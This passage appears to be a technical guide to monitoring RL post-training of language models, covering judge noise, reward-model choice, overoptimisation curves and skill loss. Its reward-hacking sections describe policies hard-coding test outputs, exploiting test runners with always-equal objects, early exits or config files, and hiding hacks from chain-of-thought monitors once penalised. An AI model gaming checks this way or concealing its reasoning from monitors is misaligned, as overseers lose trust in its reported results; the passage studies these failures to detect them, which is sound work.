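These adjustments can shrink or reverse a model's lead. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists raw and adjusted scores for the same models. On AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 40 points before length control (71.7 to 32.0) and by 7 after it. On Arena-Hard, Gemini led by 83.0 to 75.5 before style control and trailed by 73.3 to 83.2 after it. Gemini ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, at 10th against 18th. Using a style-controlled score therefore means deciding how much presentation should count, and voters may disagree with that decision.

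Length control doesn't correct for formatting, and neither method corrects for flattery or a confident tone. Length control doesn't fully correct for length either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the length-controlled win rate of a model that obeys length instructions between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

A regression also separates the effects of length and quality poorly when both rise together, as they often do during a run. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports a judge that ranked several tuned models in exactly the order of their answer lengths. The paper's new method scored 6.1 against 6.5 for ordinary DPO, but it also wrote shorter answers, so it is unclear from the scores whether quality had fallen.

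A useful cross-check is to count only the prompts on which the two answers have similar lengths. Ayyagari (2026) did this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* with a tolerance of 25%. On raw AlpacaEval win rates, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. On the length-matched prompts, two of the three ranked Opus first. This method needs no regression, but it leaves fewer prompts, and they may not be typical.

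### How much the judge matters

The two judges in the final benchmarks of Lanchantin and colleagues were GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval scores here are length-controlled win rates. (The column headings of the paper's main table are out of order, so the pairing below follows its separate list of GPT-4o scores.)

| Model | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
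| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

The online DPO model scores 83.1 on AlpacaEval with one judge, a gain of 56 points over the starting model, and 62.8 with the other, a gain of 31. Online training beats offline training with either judge. The comparison between online DPO and GRPO is closer, and its result depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO is 5 points ahead with GPT-4-1106 and 4 points behind with GPT-4o. Checkpoints of a single run are usually closer together than these models, so changing the judge can easily change which checkpoint scores highest.

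Using the same version of the judge for the whole run helps keep scores comparable, but companies withdraw old versions. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Saving every checkpoint's answers takes very little storage and lets a team rescore the whole run with a new judge if the original is withdrawn.

A fixed judge still changes some of its verdicts when it is rerun on the same answers. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical answers, with randomness in the wording turned off. Between two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 5.3% of its AlpacaEval verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.24%. Most of these changes averaged out. The top five models in Gemini's ranking were the same in all ten runs, and the limited number of prompts caused far more uncertainty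 in the ranking than the judge did.

The variance from rerunning a win-or-lose verdict is half the flip rate. For a validation set of 470 prompts, a 5.3% flip rate therefore contributes a standard error of √(0.0265 ÷ 470), or about 0.75 points. The total standard error is about 2.3 points for a win rate near 50%. Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts doesn't cancel the judge noise, which contributes a standard error of about 1.1 points to the difference, so rerunning a noisy judge is worthwhile when two candidates are close.

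Rerunning doesn't remove a judge's systematic preferences. Ayyagari took 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, for example because one was the newer generation. Gemini reproduced the expected result in all ten runs for 12 pairs, but for 4 of those 12, at least one Claude judge didn't do so consistently. On Arena-Hard, Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. This would be explained by judges favouring their own outputs, although a length cap that cut off some answers may have contributed. Either way, it makes sense to use a judge from a different family than the policy, and to add a second judge for the last few candidate checkpoints.

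### What AlpacaEval is good for

*Olmo 3* (2025) replaced AlpacaEval's original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1 to make judging more reliable, which also cut inference costs by about 90%. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with scores from the original judge. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge, since the paper's early experiments in labelling preference data for training favoured GPT-4.1 over GPT-5.

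In an appendix to the report, the team parodies the chatbot style that does well on AlpacaEval and concludes, with reservations, that the benchmark is useful. Readers like some flair, lists can make text easier to skim, and few other tests measure ordinary conversation. But the team doesn't much like the style of the highest-scoring models, and it admits that a small lab has an incentive to chase the score anyway for the attention it brings.

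The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model illustrates the problem. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 during preference tuning, then fell to 59.8 during reinforcement learning, while its MATH score rose in both stages, from 74.4 to 86.6 and then to 93.4. The ten-point fall could reflect a real loss of conversational quality or a plainer style. The win rate alone isn't enough to tell which, but reading a sample of the answers that lost would help. AlpacaEval seems much more useful here for detecting large changes than as a score to maximise.

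### Rescoring the same answers

Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added*, isolated the effect of the scorer by having several scorers grade the same saved answers. Fetanat trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under five rewards, and counted a problem as solved if a scorer accepted at least one of 32 answers. In maths, three answer-checking programs and two judge models all gave gains of 28 to 33 points, and their estimates for any one checkpoint differed by at most 1.1 points.

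On code, by contrast, over 95% of the problems counted as solved by the same measure before any training, whichever judge was used, which left little room for improvement. The gains of 0.24 to 1.43 points amount to one to six of the 421 problems. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had the same gain under the larger judge, but under the smaller judge one gained three times as much as the other.

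Fetanat withheld the scores from the code tests because an audit found that the test program had passed some code without running the tests. A programmatic scorer needs checking too, for example by running it on solutions known to be wrong.

These judges were checking correctness, which is easier to agree on than preference, so the close agreement in maths is probably a best case for preference scores. The problem with code applies directly to win rates, because an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 60% would raise one of 90% only to about 93%. The starting model's answers are therefore a poor comparison set for a long run, and answers from a somewhat stronger model leave more room for the win rate to rise. Scoring the starting model with every instrument before training shows which are already near their ceiling.

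### Choosing a model to monitor with

Benchmarks for reward models usually pair a better answer with a worse one and count how often the reward model scores the better one higher. This accuracy only weakly predicts how good a policy will be after training on the reward model, so a high leaderboard rank is not enough reason to choose a reward model as the monitor.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on maths, where correctness gives a clear measure of true quality. They had each reward model pick the best of up to 1,024 answers, and plotted both the true quality and the reward model's score as the selection became stricter. Then they computed a degree of overoptimisation:

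γ = area between the two curves ÷ area under the true-quality curve

A γ of zero means the reward model tracks true quality throughout. The value of γ predicted the quality of trained policies well (r² above 0.7), but measuring it took over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that could predict γ with less computation.

The design of the maths section in RewardBench, a popular benchmark, predicted almost nothing, with an r² between 0.01 and 0.03. It pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 that tends to be wordy. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking the maths. A design with three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models had an r² between 0.84 and 0.94. However, the design that predicted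 γ best was not the one that best predicted the results of actual training.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two runs that differed only in their reward model. The two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder case in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly through longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. *RewardBench 2* (2025), itself a reward-model benchmark, calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training results. One reason, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and others do a lot.

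The older study by Frick and colleagues is valuable because people judged the results. They tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model with nine different reward models and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. Four of the nine tuned models scored no higher than the starting model. The best predictor of a tuned model's score was its reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompt, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits the reward model's errors.

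All of this evidence is about reward models as training targets, whereas a monitor only has to rank checkpoints correctly. On the hard prompts in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, 56.6%, yet its ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. Training on it brought no improvement, but it might still make a decent monitor. However, those 20 models came from different developers and probably differ much more than the checkpoints of one run.

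The most direct way to test a candidate monitor is to score checkpoints from an earlier run that people have already ranked, including some from after the run went wrong. The monitor should be the candidate whose scores best reproduce the human ranking. It should also have a different base model and different preference data from the training reward model. Otherwise the two are likely to share biases, and their scores may never diverge, which would remove a useful warning of reward hacking.

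Having people compare every checkpoint is too slow and expensive. By Miller's planning formula, distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split takes about 785 votes, and 55% is roughly what the best of Frick and colleagues' tuned models would achieve against its starting model. In the 1,000-step schedule described earlier, two reward models could easily score all 21 evaluations, and a judge could compare outputs at the six fuller ones with about 2,800 verdicts. Human votes are most useful for comparing the last two or three candidates and for checking whether the judge agrees with people about this particular policy.

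## Detecting reward hacking from diverging scores

Reward hacking raises the score being trained on, so the training curve looks healthy, and a team needs an independent score to notice the problem. When the two scores diverge, something is wrong, but it isn't always reward hacking, because overfitting, skill loss and a faulty measurement can all produce similar curves.

### The overoptimisation curve

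Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting human judgments throughout many runs would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then trained policies on a smaller model's score and had the gold model score the policies' answers too. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

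The gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and the gold score is measured relative to the starting model's score. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty from the first section.) A larger α means faster improvement early on, and a larger β means the reward model's errors cancel the improvement sooner.

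To find the peak, differentiate with respect to d, which gives α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

and substituting this into the formula gives a peak gold score of β × d. For example, if α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4. That is a KL divergence of about 55 and a gold score 2.2 points above the starting model's. The rest of the curve looks like this:

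| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.09 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 1.49 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.03 |

The top of the curve is flat, so a team doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Any checkpoint with a KL divergence between 25 and 100 is within 6% of the best score. But training too long loses more of the gain than stopping too soon. Whatever the values of α and β, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence keeps 85% of the gain, while continuing to four times that value keeps only 61%.

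A team can fit the curve to its own run by dividing the gain in the independent score by d. This gives α − β log d, a straight line when plotted against log d. Using the line to predict the peak in advance is risky because the predicted peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, overestimating that ratio by 10% would put the predicted peak at a KL divergence of about 100 instead of 55.

Gao and colleagues found that β shrank as the reward model got larger, while α could stay the same. In the example, a small drop in β, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 181 and raises the peak score by half. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score. The penalty was therefore no better than stopping earlier in their set-up, though they warned that this could depend on the training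 settings.

A sustained fall in the independent score is much better evidence of reward hacking than a widening gap between the two scores. The gap can widen well before quality peaks, and its size means little because the two reward models use different units.

The gold model was a reward model much like the ones that learned from it, so the experiment's curve doesn't show any flaw that all of them shared. People share some of these flaws too, such as a weakness for flattery, as OpenAI discovered with a 2025 version of GPT-4o.

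### Retraining the reward model

An obvious remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters for 6,000 steps per round, using reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

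Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth round under every design tested. For most methods, the gains in gold score tapered off after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest preferences or a sample of fixed size.

Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on the previous round's result often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so a checkpoint past its peak is a bad starting point for the next round, even with a better reward model.

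Retraining the reward model complicates monitoring, because the training score comes from a different model in each round. A rise from one round to the next may only mean that the new reward model gives higher scores. Wolf and colleagues could compare rounds because their gold model stayed the same. A real project also needs an independent scorer that stays fixed.

These models were very small by current standards, so the constants won't carry over to a large run, though the shape of the curve is more likely to.

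### Divergence in real runs

*DeepSeek-R1* shows that when DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases and inaccuracies in the reward model. Because of this risk, it used the preference reward only in the last steps of training.

The cause isn't clear from the plot alone, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness. The policy may have been exploiting the reward model, or it may have become more helpful in conversation while losing some coding ability. Running a second preference scorer on the same answers would help distinguish the two. If its score also falls, the policy is probably hacking the reward. If it rises, the problem is more likely skill loss, which calls for a different remedy.

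Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, trained a model to suggest products to online shoppers, using the shop's existing ranking model as the source of reward. They measured quality by the hit rate, which is how often the product a user actually chose next appears among the model's top ten suggestions. Their method raised the hit rate from 11.01% to 12.18% at the best intermediate checkpoint, but almost half of that gain was gone by the last checkpoint, when the hit rate was 11.63%.

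The late fall in these hit rates could come from reward hacking or overfitting. Plotting the ranking model's score for held-out users next to the hit rate would help distinguish them, because reward hacking would raise that score and overfitting would not.

However, there were good reasons to distrust the reward. The ranking model had learned from logs of what users clicked and bought, and users can only click on products that the shop shows them. Xu and colleagues checked the model by having the policy propose 50 products for each user and comparing the right product's position in the policy's order with its position in the ranking model's order. On average, the ranking model moved the right product up by only half a place. With 128 proposals, which include more unusual products, the model moved it down by 0.3 places.

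The average hid large differences between cases. In the 42% of cases where the policy had put the right product outside its top third, the ranking model moved it up by 11 places. The published averages imply that in the other 58% it moved the product down by 7 or 8. Part of this contrast is regression to the mean, since a product that one model ranks unusually badly will tend to rank higher under almost any other. The check is still informative and easy to run. Any team with a set of known good answers can see how its reward model ranks them against the current policy's answers, separately for easy and hard prompts, and repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

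### Verifiers have holes too

A verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model, but a policy can still find ways to pass without solving the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* by training a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program, which they deliberately left open to three exploits: a solution could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit before the tests had run, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests behave. They used a complete test program, which played no part in training, to measure whether the solutions worked.

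The score on the incomplete tests, which the model was trained on, rose to 0.86. The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the answers were hacks, defined as answers scoring at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Between the honest phase and the hacking phase, the model produced many partial solutions, which satisfied the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. A team would see a modest gap between the two scores at that stage and could easily attribute it to missed edge cases.

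The researchers copied the policy at about step 180, when 40% of its answers were hacks, and continued training with two of the three weaknesses fixed. Within 60 steps, the policy was exploiting the remaining weakness in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which one was left. A drop in one known exploit is therefore weak evidence that the problem is fixed unless the score on the complete tests also recovers.

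### Hidden tests and what they miss

For code, the usual independent score is the pass rate on hidden tests. The team splits each problem's tests into a visible set, which supplies the reward, and a hidden set, which it uses only for monitoring. A solution that special-cases the visible tests should then fail the hidden ones. Genuine solutions also miss edge cases, so there will be some gap between the two pass rates even at the start of a run, and the team watches whether it grows.

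In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested how well this works. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder where the agent could read and edit the visible tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers distinguished outright hacks, such as writing the expected outputs into the code, from heuristics, such as always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right.

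On the 145 problems with an unambiguous correct output, the three agents produced eight solutions that passed the visible tests by hard-coding or by a heuristic. Five of these failed the hidden tests, including both hard-coded solutions. The other three used heuristics that also passed the hidden tests. Four legitimate attempts each failed a single hidden test, which makes them false positives for detecting hacks, although their code was still incorrect.

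Two of the three times that Claude Code hard-coded outputs on these problems, it covered so few cases that its answer failed the visible tests and never reached the hidden ones. Rewarding the share of tests passed would still encourage such answers, while rewarding only answers that pass every test would not.

Comparing visible and hidden test scores can't reveal an exploit of the test runner if the same faulty runner is used for both, because the exploit passes both sets. For example, an object whose equality check always returns true would pass however many hidden tests were added. Hidden tests therefore need a separate runner, ideally one that runs the policy's code in its own process and compares only the printed output.

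Gabor and colleagues also checked whether agents had edited or deleted the test files. Gemini deleted the test program in six cases, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself, but its solutions in all six were correct. An alarm based only on changes to the test files would have flagged these cases as cheating.

Judge models did better. Each judge read the problem and the final code and classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate solution that contained an adjustable parameter. However, there were only 12 true cases in 308 attempts. People reviewed the 27 flagged cases but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that fooled every method would probably not have been counted as a miss.

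On the nine ambiguous problems, each of the seven judges made three or four errors. The tests for these problems reject some valid answers, so it is harder to say what counts as cheating. Cheating was also far more common on these problems. Codex hard-coded outputs on four of the nine, compared with one of the other 145.

Problems with faulty tests are dangerous in a training set. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are honest and the tests fail them all, while one answer hard-codes the expected output and passes. GRPO gives the hack an advantage of about +3.9, more than twice what a right answer gets when four of the 16 are right. A team can look for such problems by listing those the policy failed for hundreds of steps and then suddenly solved.

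Someone still has to read the answers, because every automatic check in *EvilGenie* either missed something or flagged harmless behaviour as hacking. Random reading is inefficient when hacks are rare. If 2% of answers are hacks, a reader needs about 150 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing one, and 30 clean answers only rule out a rate above about 10% at the same confidence. It is better to start with answers that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones, answers on which two scorers disagree most, and answers to prompts whose score has jumped since the last evaluation. It also helps to read a few random answers, because an exploit that fools both scorers may not make them disagree.

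### When verifier error is only noise

Despite these failures, a verifier doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that randomly flipped the results of code tests. With up to 20% of results flipped, the average validation score stayed within about one point of the score from training with correct results.

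If the verifier flips each result with probability ε, a right answer scores 1 − ε on average and a wrong one scores ε. The difference is 1 − 2ε, so with 20% noise a right answer still scores 0.6 points more than a wrong one. On average, the updates still point in the same direction, but they are weaker or noisier. A verifier that adds the same amount to every answer's score does even less harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

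The study tested real errors. The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions, with a judge model grading each answer against a rubric. Three expensive frontier models then scored the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored, on average, within one point of those trained with the best grader, and grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the frontier models. However, the researchers picked that grader after seeing the results and ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between graders mean little.

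A grader's agreement with the frontier models poorly predicted how well it would work in training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B each had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false passes) of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as its grader got one of the best scores, 0.34. The policy graded by Qwen3 8B, the same model it started from, did worse than with no training.

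Plesner and colleagues did not investigate the cause or run a dedicated test of reward hacking. But agreement on a fixed set of answers can't show how a grader will behave once a policy has started optimising its score. The risk depends on whether the policy can cause the grader's errors. Suppose a grader passes any wrong answer that claims to have been "checked by two methods", and such answers make up 2% of all answers at the start. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, adding this claim raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Training will make the phrase more common until the grader passes every wrong answer. Errors at the same initial rate would have been harmless if they were scattered at random.

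A verifier's error rate needs to be measured at several checkpoints. Each time, a stronger grader or a person can recheck 200 answers that the verifier passed. If about 5% are wrong at every checkpoint, the errors resemble noise, though they may still be worth a closer look. If the share climbs from 5% to 12%, the policy has probably learned to exploit a flaw in the verifier, and the wrongly passed answers are likely to have something in common.

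A rising score on a well-known benchmark is not enough to show that a verifier is reliable. Plesner and colleagues cite a finding that one family of maths models improved even when trained with purely random rewards. Later papers attributed this to a bias in the training algorithm and to test problems that the models had already seen.

### Warnings before the scores diverge

Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs of hacking before it became common. They collected a fixed set of solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, and showed them to each checkpoint. The checkpoint had to state whether the solution solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it got past them. Two judge models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of solutions for which all three replies scored at least 4.

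The policy began to recognise incorrect solutions at around step 27, predict what the tests would accept at around step 47, and explain the exploit at around step 103. The warning score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began 40 steps later, near step 164.

The warning score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate did. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low warning score and 37% for those with a high one.

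This result is promising but less useful as an alarm than it sounds. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and it summarises runs that had already finished. The forecasts come from 200 checkpoints saved before hacking began, all from runs that did go on to hack, so an alarm among them could hardly be false. A team needs to know how often the alarm goes off in healthy runs.

One of the experiments shows that the warning score would keep raising false alarms after a successful repair. When the researchers switched the run to the complete tests at step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the warning score stayed at about 0.73. The score measures whether the policy understands the exploit, and the policy can understand it without using it.

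When the faulty tests came back after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Two checkpoints with the same low hack rate can therefore differ in how quickly they would start hacking again, which is a reason to prefer a checkpoint from before the hacking began.

Running the complete tests at every evaluation is a simpler alternative to the warning score. In the same experiment, the score on those tests peaked near step 100, so a team tracking it might have seen trouble about as early, though the team would have needed a few more evaluations to confirm the peak. The warning score makes more sense when a good independent check takes too many resources to run often, because it needs that check only once, to build the fixed set of solutions. It also needs examples of the exploits, so it may not help with one that nobody has thought of.

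Similar signals appeared in the policy's internal activations four to seven steps earlier than in its replies. The detectors for these signals were built with data from step 200, after hacking had become common, so a team could use them live only if it had data from a similar earlier run.

Answer length and style are easier to track, and a jump in either is a good reason to read some answers. But both change in healthy runs too. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer as its maths improved, so an alarm based on length would have gone off during a successful run. A policy's style can also change within a few steps because it has learned the answer format the verifier accepts.

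The length correction from the previous section shows how much of a rise in reward can be explained by longer answers. If length accounts for 0.6 points of a 0.7-point rise, at most 0.1 points could come from better answers. To find changes in style, a script can list the phrases whose frequency has grown most since an earlier checkpoint. A phrase that went from 2% to 40% of answers is worth checking, though it could be a useful heading as easily as an apology or a claim of certainty.

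### Why the monitor has to stay out of the reward

Policies that reason in writing before they answer sometimes describe a hack before carrying it out, so their reasoning is another source of evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, tested a monitor that read this chain of thought (CoT) during the training of a frontier reasoning model. The monitor, GPT-4o with only a prompt to guide it, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks, and much better than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

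The written reasoning is an incomplete record of what the policy knows about exploits. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, about a third of the exploit knowledge that direct questions brought out was missing from the written reasoning. The policy had no particular incentive to omit it, because the reward did not depend on what it wrote there.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

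Over the run, features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone monitoring only those terms would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Together, these figures suggest that unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

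In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same thing can happen to any independent score. If a team adds the hidden tests to the reward, they become visible tests. If it averages the second reward model into the training reward, the policy will start to exploit that model's flaws too. Adding these scores to the reward may still be worthwhile, because a better reward means less hacking, but the team then needs a new monitor.

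A team that restarts a run with new settings until its monitor stops raising alarms is selecting for runs that the monitor can't catch. This selection is much weaker than training on the monitor's score, but it adds up over many restarts, so it makes sense to keep one check, such as a human review of samples, out of day-to-day decisions.

### From a pattern to the next check

One odd evaluation is rarely enough to act on. If a healthy run has 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Waiting for a second evaluation to confirm the pattern removes most of these alarms, which matters even more if the run stops automatically. The table below lists the most likely causes, and its last column gives a check that can distinguish them.

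| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training score rises; the same scorer is flat or falling on held-out prompts | Overfitting to the training prompts | Score a fresh set of prompts and count how often training has repeated the old ones |
| Reward-model score rises; a second reward model or judge falls | Overoptimisation, often through length or style | Compare answers of similar length, then read those on which the scorers disagree most |
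| All preference scores rise; a verifiable score falls | Skill loss, or a bias that all the preference scorers share | Check that the verifier still extracts answers correctly, then have people compare answers without seeing the scores |
| Pass rate on visible tests rises; pass rate on hidden tests stalls or falls | Hard-coding, an exploit of the test program, or missed edge cases | Read the solutions that pass only the visible tests |
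| Visible and hidden pass rates both rise; a judge flags more solutions | An exploit that works on both sets of tests, heuristics that suit them, or a judge thrown off by a new style | Run new tests in a separate test program |
| Score on one group of problems jumps within a few steps | A new exploit, a faulty problem, or a newly learned answer format | Compare answers to the same problems before and after the jump |
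| Answer length or style changes suddenly; independent scores hold or rise | Real improvement, or an exploit that the scorers share | Estimate how much of the gain length explains, then read a random sample |
| Monitor raises fewer alarms; independent scores do not improve | The policy has learned to avoid the monitor | Find out whether the monitor's signal reached the reward, then use a monitor that the team has not used before |
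| Every score falls, including the trained-on score | Unstable training, or a broken evaluation | Run the starting model through the evaluation again and compare it with its original score |

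## Detecting the loss of skills the model already had

A model can lose an old skill during training without any reward hacking. It may really get better at the trained task while getting worse at something the reward never measures. An independent score of the trained task won't reveal this, because that score rises along with the reward. The team has to test the old skill directly.

In the Meta study, Lanchantin and colleagues tested their models on both kinds of task. All the runs below started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used online DPO. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

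| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both mixed | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat-only training nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but reduced MATH500 accuracy by about a quarter. That accuracy is averaged over 50 answers per problem, so sampling error can't explain the 12-point drop. When chat training followed maths training, MATH500 accuracy fell from 58.7 to 33.3, below its level before the maths stage. Maths-only training did not cause a comparable drop in chat performance.

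The researchers chose the checkpoint for the chat-only run by its chat reward, without considering maths. For the run that went from maths to chat, they used the average of the maths and chat validation scores, but the chosen checkpoint still scored only 33.3 on maths. Either the maths score had already fallen at every good checkpoint, or the chat reward outweighed it in the average. Plotting the maths score over the course of the run would show which explanation is right.

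### How training on one task damages another

A model uses the same weights for every kind of prompt, so an update that improves chat also changes how it does maths. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows this in a very small model, with 2 million parameters, trained on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after the other. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. When the training loss also included examples of the old tasks, the model kept those skills, so it had enough capacity for all four.

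Interference also occurs between closely related problems. Cui and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter policy on an earlier problem that it had partly lost the ability to solve. Its correct answers on that problem rose from 11 out of 16 to 16, but on a family of related problems that it had mastered, they fell from 64 out of 64 to 23.

If the reward doesn't test an old skill, it does nothing to stop the model from losing it. Two updates that improve chat equally get the same reinforcement, even if one of them ruins the model's ability to do algebra. GRPO can also stop reinforcing skills that the run does train, because a question no longer influences its updates once the policy answers it correctly every time.

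Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied losses of this kind, which occur even when the set of training prompts never changes. They collected the successful answers from GRPO runs and fine-tuned two copies of the starting model on them, one in the original order and the other in random order. The copy trained in the original order forgot more in all six combinations of model and task. Only the order differed between the copies, so it must have caused the extra forgetting. The forgetting persisted when the researchers kept the questions that the policy always got right, so the missing reward signal is only part of the cause.

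The loss of a skill can become permanent, because online training reinforces only what the policy still produces. On number puzzles called cryptarithms, standard training stalled within about 150 steps as the policy stopped sampling correct answers to puzzles it had previously solved. That run finished at 31.8%, while a run that kept training on a store of its earlier correct answers reached 58.6%.

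Training can also change the format or length of answers. The maths prompt in the Meta study asks the model to end with a fixed sentence containing the result in a box. A policy that has learned a more conversational ending could solve the problem and still score zero. A policy that has learned to answer briefly may skip the working it needs on harder problems.

Finally, training narrows the range of answers the policy samples. Making one successful approach more likely makes the others less likely, including rare ones that were the only way to solve certain hard problems.

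### A study in which chat training improved maths

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on chat prompts with a reward model, and its MATH500 score rose from 71.6 to 79.2, almost as high as the 79.8 from training on maths with a verifier. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Lanchantin and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
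| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Chat prompts | 1,000 from WildChat | 5,000 from UltraFeedback |
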